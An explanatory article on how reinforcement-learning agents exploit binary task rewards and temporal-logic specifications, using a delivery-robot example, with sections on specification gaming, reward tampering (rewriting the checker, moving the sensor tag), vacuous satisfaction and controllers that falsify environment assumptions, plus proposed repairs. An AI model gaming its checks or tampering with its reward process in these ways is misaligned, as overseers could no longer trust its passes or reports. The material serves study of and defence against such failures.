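# Exploiting binary task rewards: how agents can satisfy a Boolean specification in unintended ways

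## Binary task rewards and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. The simplest kind of reward is a binary task reward, which is 1 if the attempt passed a check and 0 if it did not. Binary rewards suit tasks with a clear criterion for success, such as writing a program that passes all its tests or reaching a charging station before the battery runs out. But an attempt can pass the check without accomplishing the task. With enough training, an agent may find an exploit, which is behaviour that passes the check but defeats the point of the task.

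### A delivery robot and its checker

Suppose an office robot's job is to bring a parcel to room 12. At each moment the robot and its surroundings are in some state (where the robot is, where the parcel is, which doors are open), and the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or opening its gripper. The full sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. For a language model, the trajectory is its response, or its whole run if it uses tools. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy determines only how probable each trajectory is, because the rule may involve chance and so may the building, where doors stick and people step into corridors.

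The office manager now writes a specification, which is a condition that every trajectory either satisfies or does not. In this case, the parcel must be in room 12 when the attempt ends. A checker tests whether each attempt meets the condition. It could consist of a radio tag on the parcel, a tag reader on the room's ceiling, and a small program that queries the reader when the attempt ends and outputs a 1 or a 0. Many papers call the checker a "verifier", and for other tasks it may be a test suite, a trained classifier or a second language model acting as judge.

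The accepted set, A, contains all the trajectories that the checker rewards. The manager would call only some trajectories a success if she had watched the whole attempt, and these form the intended set, G. Nobody has written G down in full. For example, the manager took for granted that the parcel would arrive unbroken, as it does in every trajectory in G. Suppose the robot stops in the doorway and throws the parcel across the room, breaking the contents. The checker still issues a 1 because the tag is in room 12, so this trajectory is in A but outside G. The exploits are exactly the trajectories in H = A \ G ("A minus G"), which are the checker's false positives.

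Checkers can also reject good behaviour. The robot may set the parcel down gently behind a steel cabinet that blocks the tag's signal. That trajectory is in G but outside A, so it is a false negative. False negatives can slow or distort learning by withholding reward from good behaviour, but agents can't exploit them, since no policy earns more reward by producing them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on the verdicts of automatic checkers. The paper assumes there are no false negatives. Under this assumption, G lies wholly inside A, and every accepted response is either correct or an exploit. This simplifies the mathematics, but real checkers do produce false negatives.

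A short calculation shows why a binary reward gives the agent no reason to stay out of H. Average the reward over all the trajectories a policy might produce:

expected reward = 1 × Pr(A) + 0 × Pr(not A) = Pr(A) = Pr(A ∩ G) + Pr(H)

Expected reward depends on the total fraction of attempts that pass the check, whether they pass properly or through an exploit. A policy that delivers the parcel properly in 80 percent of attempts and fails the check in the rest earns 0.8 on average. So does a policy that delivers properly in 10 percent of attempts and flings the parcel into the room in another 70 percent. Moya and colleagues use the term "hacked share" for the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits, which is zero for the first policy and 87.5 percent for the second. During training, the hacked share can rise or fall while the expected reward climbs. If flinging lands the parcel in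 the room more reliably than steering round the desks does, flinging earns the higher expected reward.

### "Eventually" and "always"

The manager's condition concerns only the last state of an attempt, but many requirements concern the whole attempt, such as picking up the key before going to the door or not hitting anyone on the way. Engineers often write these requirements in linear temporal logic, or LTL. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) introduces LTL with the example of a robot that surveys an office floor. LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state. Let p stand for "the parcel is in room 12" and c for "the robot is touching a person".

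Temporal operators turn such statements into conditions on sequences of states. "Eventually p", written ◇p or F p, holds if p is true now or at some later time. "Always p", written □p or G p, holds if p is true now and at every later time. Each operator can define the other. For example, □p is the same as ¬◇¬p, where ¬ means "not", because p is always true exactly when it never fails. The symbols ◇ and □ avoid confusion between the operator G and the intended set G.

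A first formula for the robot might be

◇p ∧ □¬c

with ∧ for "and": at some time the parcel is in room 12, and at no time does the robot touch a person. There is already a gap in it. A robot that carries the parcel into the room and straight out again satisfies ◇p, because one moment in the room is enough. The manager wanted the parcel to stay there, and for that she must nest the operators:

◇□p ∧ □¬c

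The formula ◇□p requires that, from some moment on, the parcel stays in room 12. For an attempt with a last state, this is equivalent to the original condition that p is true at the end. Swapping the two symbols gives a different task, □◇p, which requires p to be true infinitely often. Tumova and colleagues recommend this pattern for patrols. They also list a pattern for requests, □(r → ◇d), which requires every request r to be eventually met by a delivery d. This formula is also satisfied if no request ever comes, a loophole known as vacuous satisfaction.

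*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives an example of a longer task, a formula with three nested "eventually" goals that the agent must reach in order and one "always not" for a place it must avoid throughout. The paper treats the set of trajectories that satisfy a formula as the specification itself. If a program evaluates the formula faithfully, that set is A, and the calculation above still applies unchanged. In *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents trained on LTL tasks, Guo, Işik and colleagues (2026) define a policy's probability of satisfying a formula as the expected value of an indicator that is 1 on satisfying trajectories and 0 on all others. They define the best policy as one that maximizes this probability.

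This precision is useful because everyone who evaluates a formula correctly gets the same answer, even if they would disagree about what an English sentence covers. However, the formula only settles the boundary of A, while G is still defined only by what the manager has in mind. For example, the flung parcel satisfies ◇□p ∧ □¬c as long as it hits nobody.

### Names for the failure

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gave that term its usual definition: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their cases, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification, they note, would also require the red block's top face to be above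 its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Logically, these requirements are joined by "and", so forgetting one can enlarge A but never shrink it. They add that a weaker learning algorithm may never find an intricate solution that a stronger one does, so a slightly wrong specification can work well for years and then fail when the agent improves.

"Reward hacking" is the other common name, but usage varies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and reserves "reward hacking" for exploiting the reward signal or evaluation machinery such as a test harness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation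 function, even after training. The paper counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. With a binary reward, meeting both conditions means belonging to H.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the narrower term "reward tampering" only for cases in which the agent improperly influences the process that produces the reward. They exclude merely gaming a reward function. They distinguish tampering with the function from tampering with its inputs. The delivery robot would tamper with the function if it rewrote the checker program to always issue a 1, and with the inputs if it peeled off the tag and left it under the reader while the parcel stayed in the van.

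In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) find the line between tampering and gaming imprecise. They count tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering whose effects show up in the state. The peeled tag supports this view, since one could as easily describe it as a clever way of satisfying "the tag is in room 12". Both descriptions put the trajectory in H, provided A contains whatever the checker actually rewards.

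Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, does not require a fault in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which the agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which also meant collecting the coin during training but not afterwards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a similar failure in a 3D world where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated negative rewards, even though it could observe them.

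Trajectories of this kind are not exploits in the terms used here. Suppose the robot trained in a building where only room 12 had a blue door, and it now works in another building where the blue door belongs to the boiler room. It drives to the boiler room, and the checker returns 0. The trajectory is outside both A and G. A better checker would not have helped during training, because every trip to the blue door was a true success then. Variety in training can help. In one of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, agents trained on short episodes full of monsters kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on episodes four times as long, in which the monsters did run out, switched to collecting apples as the designers wanted.

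### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues put reward hacking into mathematical form. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Write J₁(π) for the expected total proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected total true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

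A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if switching from one policy π to another policy π′ never increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward.

Their opening example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2).

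In that example the robot has only eight policies, one for each selection of rooms. The paper's main theorem is a discouraging result about much larger sets of policies. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set. The last condition means roughly that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. If a pair of rewards is then unhackable, and neither is trivial (the same in expectation for every policy), the two rank all the policies in the set identically. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, in which one of the rewards must be constant, and omits the case of identical rankings.

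A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. In the space of these frequencies, policies with the same proxy reward therefore lie on a flat surface, as do policies with the same true reward. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards are parallel, some directions increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward, and any open set of policies has room for a small step in such a direction. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid the problem, because both sets still contain open sets.

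As a small worked example, suppose the delivery robot's proxy reward is the checker's verdict, and its true reward is 1 for a trajectory in G and 0 otherwise. Both rewards are given on the last step, and the last state records everything needed to determine them. The robot has three plans, each of which it always carries out as planned: carry the parcel in (accepted and intended), throw it in (accepted only), or wait in the corridor (neither). A policy assigns a probability to each plan.

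| Policy | Carry | Fling | Wait | Expected binary reward | Probability of true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| π′ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The reward ranks π′ above π, but true success ranks π above π′, so the pair is hackable. This result doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. For any policy that gives each plan some probability, moving one percentage point from carrying and one from waiting to flinging raises the expected reward by 0.01 and lowers the probability of success by 0.01.

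If the robot must commit to a single plan, reward and success now count as an unhackable pair. Carrying has reward 1 and success 1, flinging has 1 and 0, and waiting has 0 and 0, so no two plans are ranked in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set of policies every reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, two non-trivial rewards must either agree or conflict.) An unhackable pair can still fail the manager, because carrying and flinging tie at 1 and a robot that flings every parcel has maximised its reward. The definition rules out only strict reversals, and a binary reward produces ties between G and H. If the robot drops the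 parcel in the corridor on 5 percent of carries, and only 1 percent of throws miss the room, then flinging earns 0.99 against 0.95 for carrying, and the tie becomes a reversal.

The theorem's exception for identical rankings covers some quite inaccurate checkers. For example, a tag reader might miss 10 percent of true successes and wrongly accept 5 percent of failures, purely at random. If a policy truly succeeds with probability s, its expected reward is 0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.85s. This rises with s, so the tag reader still ranks all policies correctly. A checker is hackable when some behaviours cause an error more often than others.

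A reward can be hackable without ever being hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because a single pair of misranked policies is enough to meet it, even if no training run would ever visit them. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a designer worries about. It requires that the proxy and the true reward correlate under a reference policy, and it counts the proxy as hackable if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the clumsy robot's reference policy is to carry 60 percent of the time, fling 10 percent and wait 30 percent, it succeeds in 57 percent of attempts. The correlation between reward and success is then about 0.81, high enough to convince most people that the checker works. But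 the policy with the highest expected reward flings every time and never succeeds, so the reward is hackable under this definition.

### What a reward paid once prevents

The best-known case of a misspecified reward involved a game score rather than a binary reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

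A single reward of 1 for finishing the race rules this out, because laps of the lagoon earn nothing and no trajectory can collect more than 1. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar exploit from research on the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so they could damage them again. A single reward for winning the battle would have left nothing to gain from repeating the cycle. Giving the reward only once matters as much as making it binary. If the manager gave the delivery robot a reward of 1 every time the parcel arrived in room 12, the robot could collect more by repeatedly carrying it out and back in.

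A designer can also remove the incentive to loop while keeping intermediate rewards. Krakovna and colleagues class the CoastRunners points as badly designed reward shaping (extra reward on the way to the goal). *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites the standard remedy, which comes from a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any function that scores states and γ is the discount on future reward, it doesn't change the optimal policy. With γ = 1, the terms cancel along any path that returns to its starting state, so the extra reward for a full circuit of the lagoon would add up to zero.

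Designers accept the risk of intermediate rewards because a reward that comes only at the end can be too rare to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, the final goal is to carry an amulet out from the bottom of the dungeon, which a program can easily detect. But according to Dharna and colleagues, agents reach this goal so rarely that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. A binary reward for the amulet would not have rewarded this behavior, but agents would have learned almost nothing from it. It would also have given the same reward of 1 for an amulet obtained through a bug in the game.

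## Formulas that accept inaction, empty conditions and broken assumptions

Suppose the office manager has a perfect checker, so the accepted set A contains exactly the trajectories that satisfy her formula. The robot can still find exploits, because the formula may omit something she took for granted.

### Doing nothing and doing anything

If the manager's only formula were □¬c, with c still standing for "the robot is touching a person", the robot could satisfy it by staying on its charger with the motors off. This would earn the maximum reward of 1, while most other policies would earn less on average, because every trip down the corridor risks brushing against somebody. Training on this formula alone therefore pushes the robot towards staying on the charger. Logicians call such a requirement a safety property. Any trajectory that violates it does so at some definite moment, so an agent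 can avoid a violation by freezing before that moment.

The best-known case of freezing comes from a program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games. The program used a recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tended to go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them further. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces carelessly because each one it dropped earned a few points immediately. When the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused. An agent rewarded for satisfying □¬(game over) would be in the same situation at that point, since every way of playing on led to a loss and pausing did not, although Murphy had given his program neither a binary reward nor a temporal formula.

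Designers usually fix this by adding a requirement that something happen. The formula ◇□p ∧ □¬c also requires the parcel to end up in room 12, so the robot on the charger gets a reward of 0. For Tetris, a designer could require new pieces to keep falling, which rules out an endless pause.

A pure "eventually" requirement has the opposite defect. The formula ◇p is true if the parcel reaches room 12 at any point, whatever else happens. The robot may knock over the plants and wedge the fire door open on its way, then run its battery flat in the doorway so that nobody can get in, and the trajectory is still in A. The manager can add □¬(a plant falls over) and □¬(the fire door is wedged open), but she can rule out only the damage she has thought of.

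Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) discuss a small version of this problem in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. Their example is an arbiter, a component that receives requests for a shared resource and answers them with grants. A formula that requires a grant for every request also allows grants that nobody requested. The designer could list every situation in which the arbiter should not issue a grant, but Bloem and colleagues consider this tedious and error-prone for larger systems, and remark that someone who has to specify behaviour in that much detail might as well write the program. They suggest assigning a penalty to each unnecessary grant and choosing, among the systems that satisfy the formula, one with the lowest penalty. This works for an arbiter because unnecessary grants are the only kind of waste. An office robot can do damage in many ways, and someone would have to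 set a penalty for each.

The manager has no formal test for whether her list is long enough. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, point out that completeness has no formal definition because it depends on what the designer intends. They can say only that a specification is complete if the designer would accept everything that satisfies it. In the notation used here, that means A lies inside the intended set G.

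### Conditions that never come true

On a day with no requests r, the formula □(r → ◇d) holds vacuously without any deliveries d. This is acceptable to the manager if nobody wanted anything, but it becomes a problem when the robot can influence whether requests arrive. If people call the robot by pressing a button on its back, it can satisfy the formula without delivering anything by backing against a wall so that nobody can reach the button.

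In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) give an example where such a loophole shows up indirectly. A robot had to avoid an obstacle at all times and visit a target region whenever it received a "moveit" signal. The signal could arrive only if the robot's controller had announced "ready" one step earlier, but nothing required that announcement. The controller could therefore meet the specification without ever sending the robot to the target. Their tool computes how many glitches a controller can tolerate, where a glitch is a moment when an assumption fails, such as the robot not moving as commanded. The target was one cell from the obstacle, so they expected the answer to be one, but the tool reported five. After they added a requirement to announce "ready" repeatedly, the answer fell to one.

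A system can also satisfy a conditional formula by delivering the result whether or not the condition holds. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter for two processes, with the formulas □(r₁ → ◇g₁) and □(r₂ → ◇g₂) and a rule against granting both at once. An arbiter can satisfy all three by alternating between g₁ and g₂ forever, ignoring the requests. To tie grants to requests, they suggest replacing the arrow with "if and only if", as in □(r₁ ↔ ◇g₁). Read literally, this is too strong. Suppose process 1 makes no request at the first step but makes one at the second. The missing request rules out every later grant, while the request at the second step requires one, so no arbiter can satisfy the formula. The designer needed a narrower requirement that a process receive no grant before its first request, and no further grant until it makes another.

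Verification engineers have a standard way of finding such problems, known as vacuity detection. It extends model checking, in which a program establishes whether every trajectory a system can produce satisfies a formula. Beer and colleagues, who gave the first formal treatment of vacuity, call a formula vacuously satisfied if some part of it makes no difference, so that the system would still pass whatever one wrote in that part's place. Tools test this by replacing the part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and running the model checker again. For □(r → ◇d) there are two replacements to try:

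- Replacing d with "false" leaves □¬r, which means that no request ever arrives. A system that satisfies this on every trajectory has passed without needing to deliver anything, like the robot with its back to the wall.
- Replacing r with "true" leaves □◇d, which means that deliveries go on for ever. A system that satisfies this on every trajectory has passed without paying attention to requests, like the alternating arbiter.

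A trajectory that satisfies the original formula but violates the harder one is an interesting witness, because it shows that the replaced part affects whether the formula holds.

Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. This is one group's experience, and the designs were the work of engineers who were trying to build something useful. An optimiser that searches for any way to pass has no such inclination, so there is little reason to expect a lower rate from it. (Theorem statements and program contracts can be vacuous too.)

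Ben-David and Kupferman later noted, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, that users regard some vacuity warnings as meaningless and that nobody had yet studied how to rank them by importance. For example, a robot that brings the mail every morning, whether or not anybody asks for it, satisfies □(r → ◇d) vacuously, but most offices would be happy with that behavior. Testing raises a further difficulty, because a test suite covers only some of a system's trajectories. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a weaker notion of vacuity for this case. Its method removes some transitions from the automaton that represents the formula to find tests that passed vacuously.

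### The robot that blocks its own corridor

The manager now wants deliveries to continue indefinitely, but she knows that the robot can do nothing while builders occupy the only corridor. To be fair to it, she adds a condition. Let k stand for "the corridor is clear". Her formula is

□◇k → □◇d

or, in words, "if the corridor is clear again and again, then parcels are delivered again and again". The part before the arrow is an assumption about the environment, and the part after it is the robot's guarantee. An implication is true if its first part is false or its second part is true, so the formula is equivalent to

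◇□¬k ∨ □◇d

with ∨ for "or". Either there comes a moment after which the corridor is never clear again, or deliveries go on for ever. The robot drives to the narrowest point of the corridor and switches itself off. From then on k is false at every step, which makes the left-hand side true. The robot has satisfied the formula, and it will never deliver another parcel.

Parking is also the best policy under a binary reward. Suppose an honest robot keeps delivering for ever with probability 0.9, and otherwise gets stuck in the lift while people go on using the corridor. Its expected reward is 0.9, while the parked robot's is 1. Parking has the higher expected reward whenever honest delivery has any chance of failing.

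Exploits like this one are familiar from reactive synthesis, in which a program builds a controller from a formula. The designer first divides the atomic propositions into inputs, which the environment sets (sensor readings, for instance), and outputs, which the controller sets. The program then treats the task as an endless game in which the environment chooses inputs and the controller responds with outputs. The controller wins if the resulting infinite trajectory satisfies the formula. The program looks for a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs. If it finds one, that strategy becomes the controller, which is correct by construction and doesn't need to be tested against the formula. If no such strategy exists, the formula is unrealizable and the designer has to change it.

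Designers almost always need assumptions about the environment, because the controller must win against the worst possible one. An environment that blocks the corridor forever defeats every controller for □◇d, so that formula alone is unrealizable. Adding □◇k as an assumption makes it realizable. But the game treats the environment as an opponent, so the controller can also win by forcing it to violate □◇k.

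*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) illustrates this with a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so a robot can change levels only through the two middle cells. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The formula's assumption is that a second robot in the same maze keeps visiting the other two corners, which means it must keep leaving the middle. A person would have the robots take turns going through the middle.

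Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs. In the resulting strategy, if the second robot sets off through the middle, the controlled robot waits until it has reached the upper level, then drives to the lower left corner and stays there for good, so the second robot can never visit that corner again. If the second robot delays at the start, the controlled robot immediately parks in the middle passage and never leaves. In both cases the assumption fails and the formula holds, although the controlled robot has stopped doing its rounds. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

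Slugs works with a restricted class of formulas called GR(1), or generalized reactivity of rank 1. The core of a GR(1) formula is an implication like the manager's, with one or more "again and again" assumptions on the left and one or more "again and again" guarantees on the right. Designers accept the restriction because synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, while GR(1) synthesis takes time quadratic in the size of the game. The standard algorithm works backwards from the goal states and gives every winning state a rank, which the controller uses to choose its moves. In a small game that Majumdar and colleagues work through, a state from which the controller can force its way to the goal has the same rank as a state from which it can keep the assumption false forever, so a controller that follows the ranks can't distinguish them.

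### Four goals for a controller

Bloem and colleagues compare the situation to that of a football coach who promises the club's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. They then propose four goals for a desirable system.

The first goal, "Be Correct!", is to fulfil the guarantees whenever the environment fulfils the assumptions. The parked robot meets this goal. The second, "Don't be Lazy!", is to provide the best possible service even after an assumption has failed. The paper's example is a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the implication is already satisfied and the system may stop serving all of them, whereas a sensible system would respond a little late or turn the extra plane away. The third, "Never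 Give Up!", is to keep trying even when no strategy can guarantee success, because the environment may be friendlier than the worst case. The last, "Cooperate!", is to allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions, and the parked robot violates this goal most plainly.

Ordinary synthesis from an implication meets only the first goal. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches, including the ordinary one, and found none that met all four. They also drew up tables of how desirable each outcome is under different views of the problem. Applied to the corridor, three of them look like this:

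| Corridor keeps clearing | Deliveries continue | Plain implication | Guarantees preferred | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| no | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but suppose we treat them as rewards. Let s be the probability that an honest robot keeps delivering, and assume that the corridor keeps clearing even when the robot fails. Under "guarantees preferred", an honest robot earns 2s on average and a parked robot earns 1, so parking is still the better choice for a robot that succeeds less than half the time. Under "cooperation", an honest robot earns 0.25 + 0.75s on average and a parked robot earns nothing. The decisive change is in the bottom row, where a blocked corridor with no deliveries now ranks below an honest failure.

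### Repairs and their limits

GR(1) synthesis includes a partial defence. Under its "strict" reading of the implication, a controller loses if it violates a safety guarantee before the environment has violated a safety assumption. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with an arbiter that must grant each request at the next step. The assumptions are that requests keep coming for ever and that no request is repeated before a grant. If the arbiter never grants anything, the environment cannot make a second request without breaking the second assumption, so the assumptions cannot both hold and the ordinary implication is true. The strict reading excludes this arbiter because it first fails to grant a request before the environment has violated a safety assumption. But if the guarantee is changed to "grant each request eventually", the exploit works again, because there is no moment at which the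 arbiter has definitely violated the guarantee. The strict reading fails to exclude the parked robot for the same reason, since at any moment it might still deliver later.

Vacuity detection does catch the parked robot. Replacing d with "false" in □◇k → □◇d leaves ◇□¬k, which the parked robot satisfies on every trajectory. Synthesis tools can include this check. Kress-Gazit and Torfah cite a method by Bloem, Chockler, Ebrahimi and Strichman that accepts a system only if it has at least one interesting witness for every part of the formula. The method can then search repeatedly for a system with more witnesses than the last. In tests on three arbiters, Bloem and colleagues deleted clauses from a complete specification and ran the method on the rest. All three resulting systems also satisfied the deleted clauses, though Bloem and colleagues stress that this isn't guaranteed. For some formulas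 the search never ends, because a larger system can always be less vacuous than the one before.

A vacuity check that requires only one interesting witness is weak protection against an agent that gains from blocking the corridor. Suppose the robot delivers as intended if the first person it meets in the morning wears a red scarf, but parks in the corridor if it meets anyone else first. The trajectory with the scarf is an interesting witness, so the robot passes the check even though it blocks the corridor most of the time.

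Majumdar and colleagues propose requiring that, whatever has happened so far, the environment can still make its assumptions come true while the controller follows its strategy. They call this property non-conflictingness. The robot with the scarf rule lacks it, because once the robot has parked, nobody can clear the corridor. To find strategies that have the property, they modify the standard algorithm so that a controller may wait in a state only if some path onward remains open, even if taking it depends on the other player. The new algorithm has one more level of nested iteration but the same quadratic bound on its running time. For the maze, it produces the strategy in which the robots take turns. The controller may still be able to keep reaching its own goals forever without the assumptions holding, and they prevent this by adding the assumptions to its goals.

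Majumdar and colleagues also observe that no condition on single trajectories can express non-conflictingness. Suppose a robot parks in an office corridor and never moves. For any one of its endless trajectories, there could be a second, yielding robot that behaves identically as long as the people around it do exactly what they did on that trajectory, and makes way as soon as they do anything else. The yielding robot is non-conflicting, because people can always do something else. A checker that never fails a non-conflicting robot must therefore accept the trajectory. The same reasoning applies to every trajectory of the parked robot, so the checker must accept them all, and the parked robot earns 1 every time. A binary reward grades one trajectory at a time, but telling the robots apart requires knowing how each would have responded to things that people did not do on that trajectory.

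Even where a designer can enforce non-conflictingness, it only keeps the corridor available in principle and does not limit how long people must wait. A robot that makes way for one minute a year, and delivers a parcel whenever somebody uses that minute, satisfies both the formula and non-conflictingness.

The remaining approach is to write assumptions that the robot cannot falsify. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) requires an assumption to constrain only the environment, meaning that some environment could satisfy it whatever the system did. The manager's □◇k fails this test, since the staff cannot clear a corridor with a dead robot in it. Bloem and colleagues mention a similar guideline by D'Ippolito and colleagues, which a tool can check by solving the game with the players' roles swapped, but they consider it rather strong. Many reasonable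 assumptions about an office, such as that people can get to their desks, are true only because the robot stays out of the way.

To find the positions from which a controller can break an assumption, Ehlers and Raman add an impossible guarantee to the formula. The controller can then win only by breaking an assumption, so they look for positions from which it can still win. They tried this on two robots sharing a workspace, with the assumption that when the robots are next to each other and the first does not move, the second eventually will. They found that the first robot could break this assumption by trapping the second in a dead end. They then reworded the assumption so that it also counted as satisfied in the top row of the workspace. The formula was still realizable, and they found no position from which the first robot could break the new assumption.

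The manager could do the same for her corridor by using the assumption □◇(k ∨ b), where b means "the robot is in the corridor". A robot parked in the corridor now keeps the assumption true, so it earns 0 unless it delivers parcels. But a robot that can carry parcels can also carry a crate. It could leave one in the corridor and return to its charger, and the assumption would then fail because both k and b would stay false. The check would uncover this trick only if the manager's model of the office included crates.

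Chatterjee and colleagues show that in some cases there is no unique weakest assumption, so the designer has to decide which one fits the real environment. In one example, an arbiter must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything immediately after a "cancel" signal, which is impossible if the environment sends "cancel" forever. Assuming that "cancel" never comes would solve the problem, but the synthesised arbiter would then ignore the signal. Assuming that the signal pauses again and again is better, though it restricts the environment even when nobody has requested anything. They work through several more candidates and find infinitely many adequate assumptions between two of them.

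If the robot learns by trial and error, the manager has the simpler option of deleting the assumption and rewarding □◇d alone. A synthesis tool would reject that formula as unrealizable because no strategy can guarantee success in the worst case, but a learning agent needs only a reasonable chance of success in the building where it trains. The parked robot then earns 0, and so does the robot that leaves a crate behind. However, a robot that behaves as intended also earns 0 if the builders never leave. The new reward also gives the robot a reason to get past the builders itself, and □◇d is satisfied even if it does so by shoving their ladder aside.

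## Turning a temporal formula into a reward

Suppose the manager's formula is finally right, so the trajectories that satisfy ◇□p ∧ □¬c are exactly the ones she would call a success. A and G are then the same set, and no exploits are left. But a learning algorithm needs a number after every action, so someone has to decide when to reward the agent and by how much. If the expected total reward no longer equals the probability of satisfying the formula, the agent may learn a policy that fails more often than necessary.

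### From formula to automaton

The first difficulty is memory. When the robot stands in room 12 with the parcel, the building may look the same whether or not the robot bumped into somebody on the way, yet the reward has to differ. The usual solution is to compile the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as the attempt unfolds. Two partial attempts share a state if exactly the same continuations would make both of them successful. For the manager's formula, three states are enough:

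- "Out" means that the robot has touched nobody and the parcel is not in room 12.
- "In" means that the robot has touched nobody and the parcel is in room 12. This is the accepting state.
- "Spoiled" means that the robot has touched somebody. The automaton never leaves this state.

After each action, a labelling function determines whether p and c are true. If c is true, the automaton moves to "spoiled". Otherwise it moves to "in" or "out", depending on p.

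The next step is to combine the automaton with the environment. Each state of the combined system, called the product, is a pair such as (robot beside the lift with the parcel, "out"). When the robot acts, the building changes with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton moves according to the new label. The product state contains everything the reward depends on, as standard learning algorithms require. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give a reward of 1 if the attempt ends in an accepting state and 0 at every other step, so the expected reward is still the probability of satisfying the formula. Building the automaton can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but they note that the formulas people write are often simple and that existing tools handle these in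 milliseconds.

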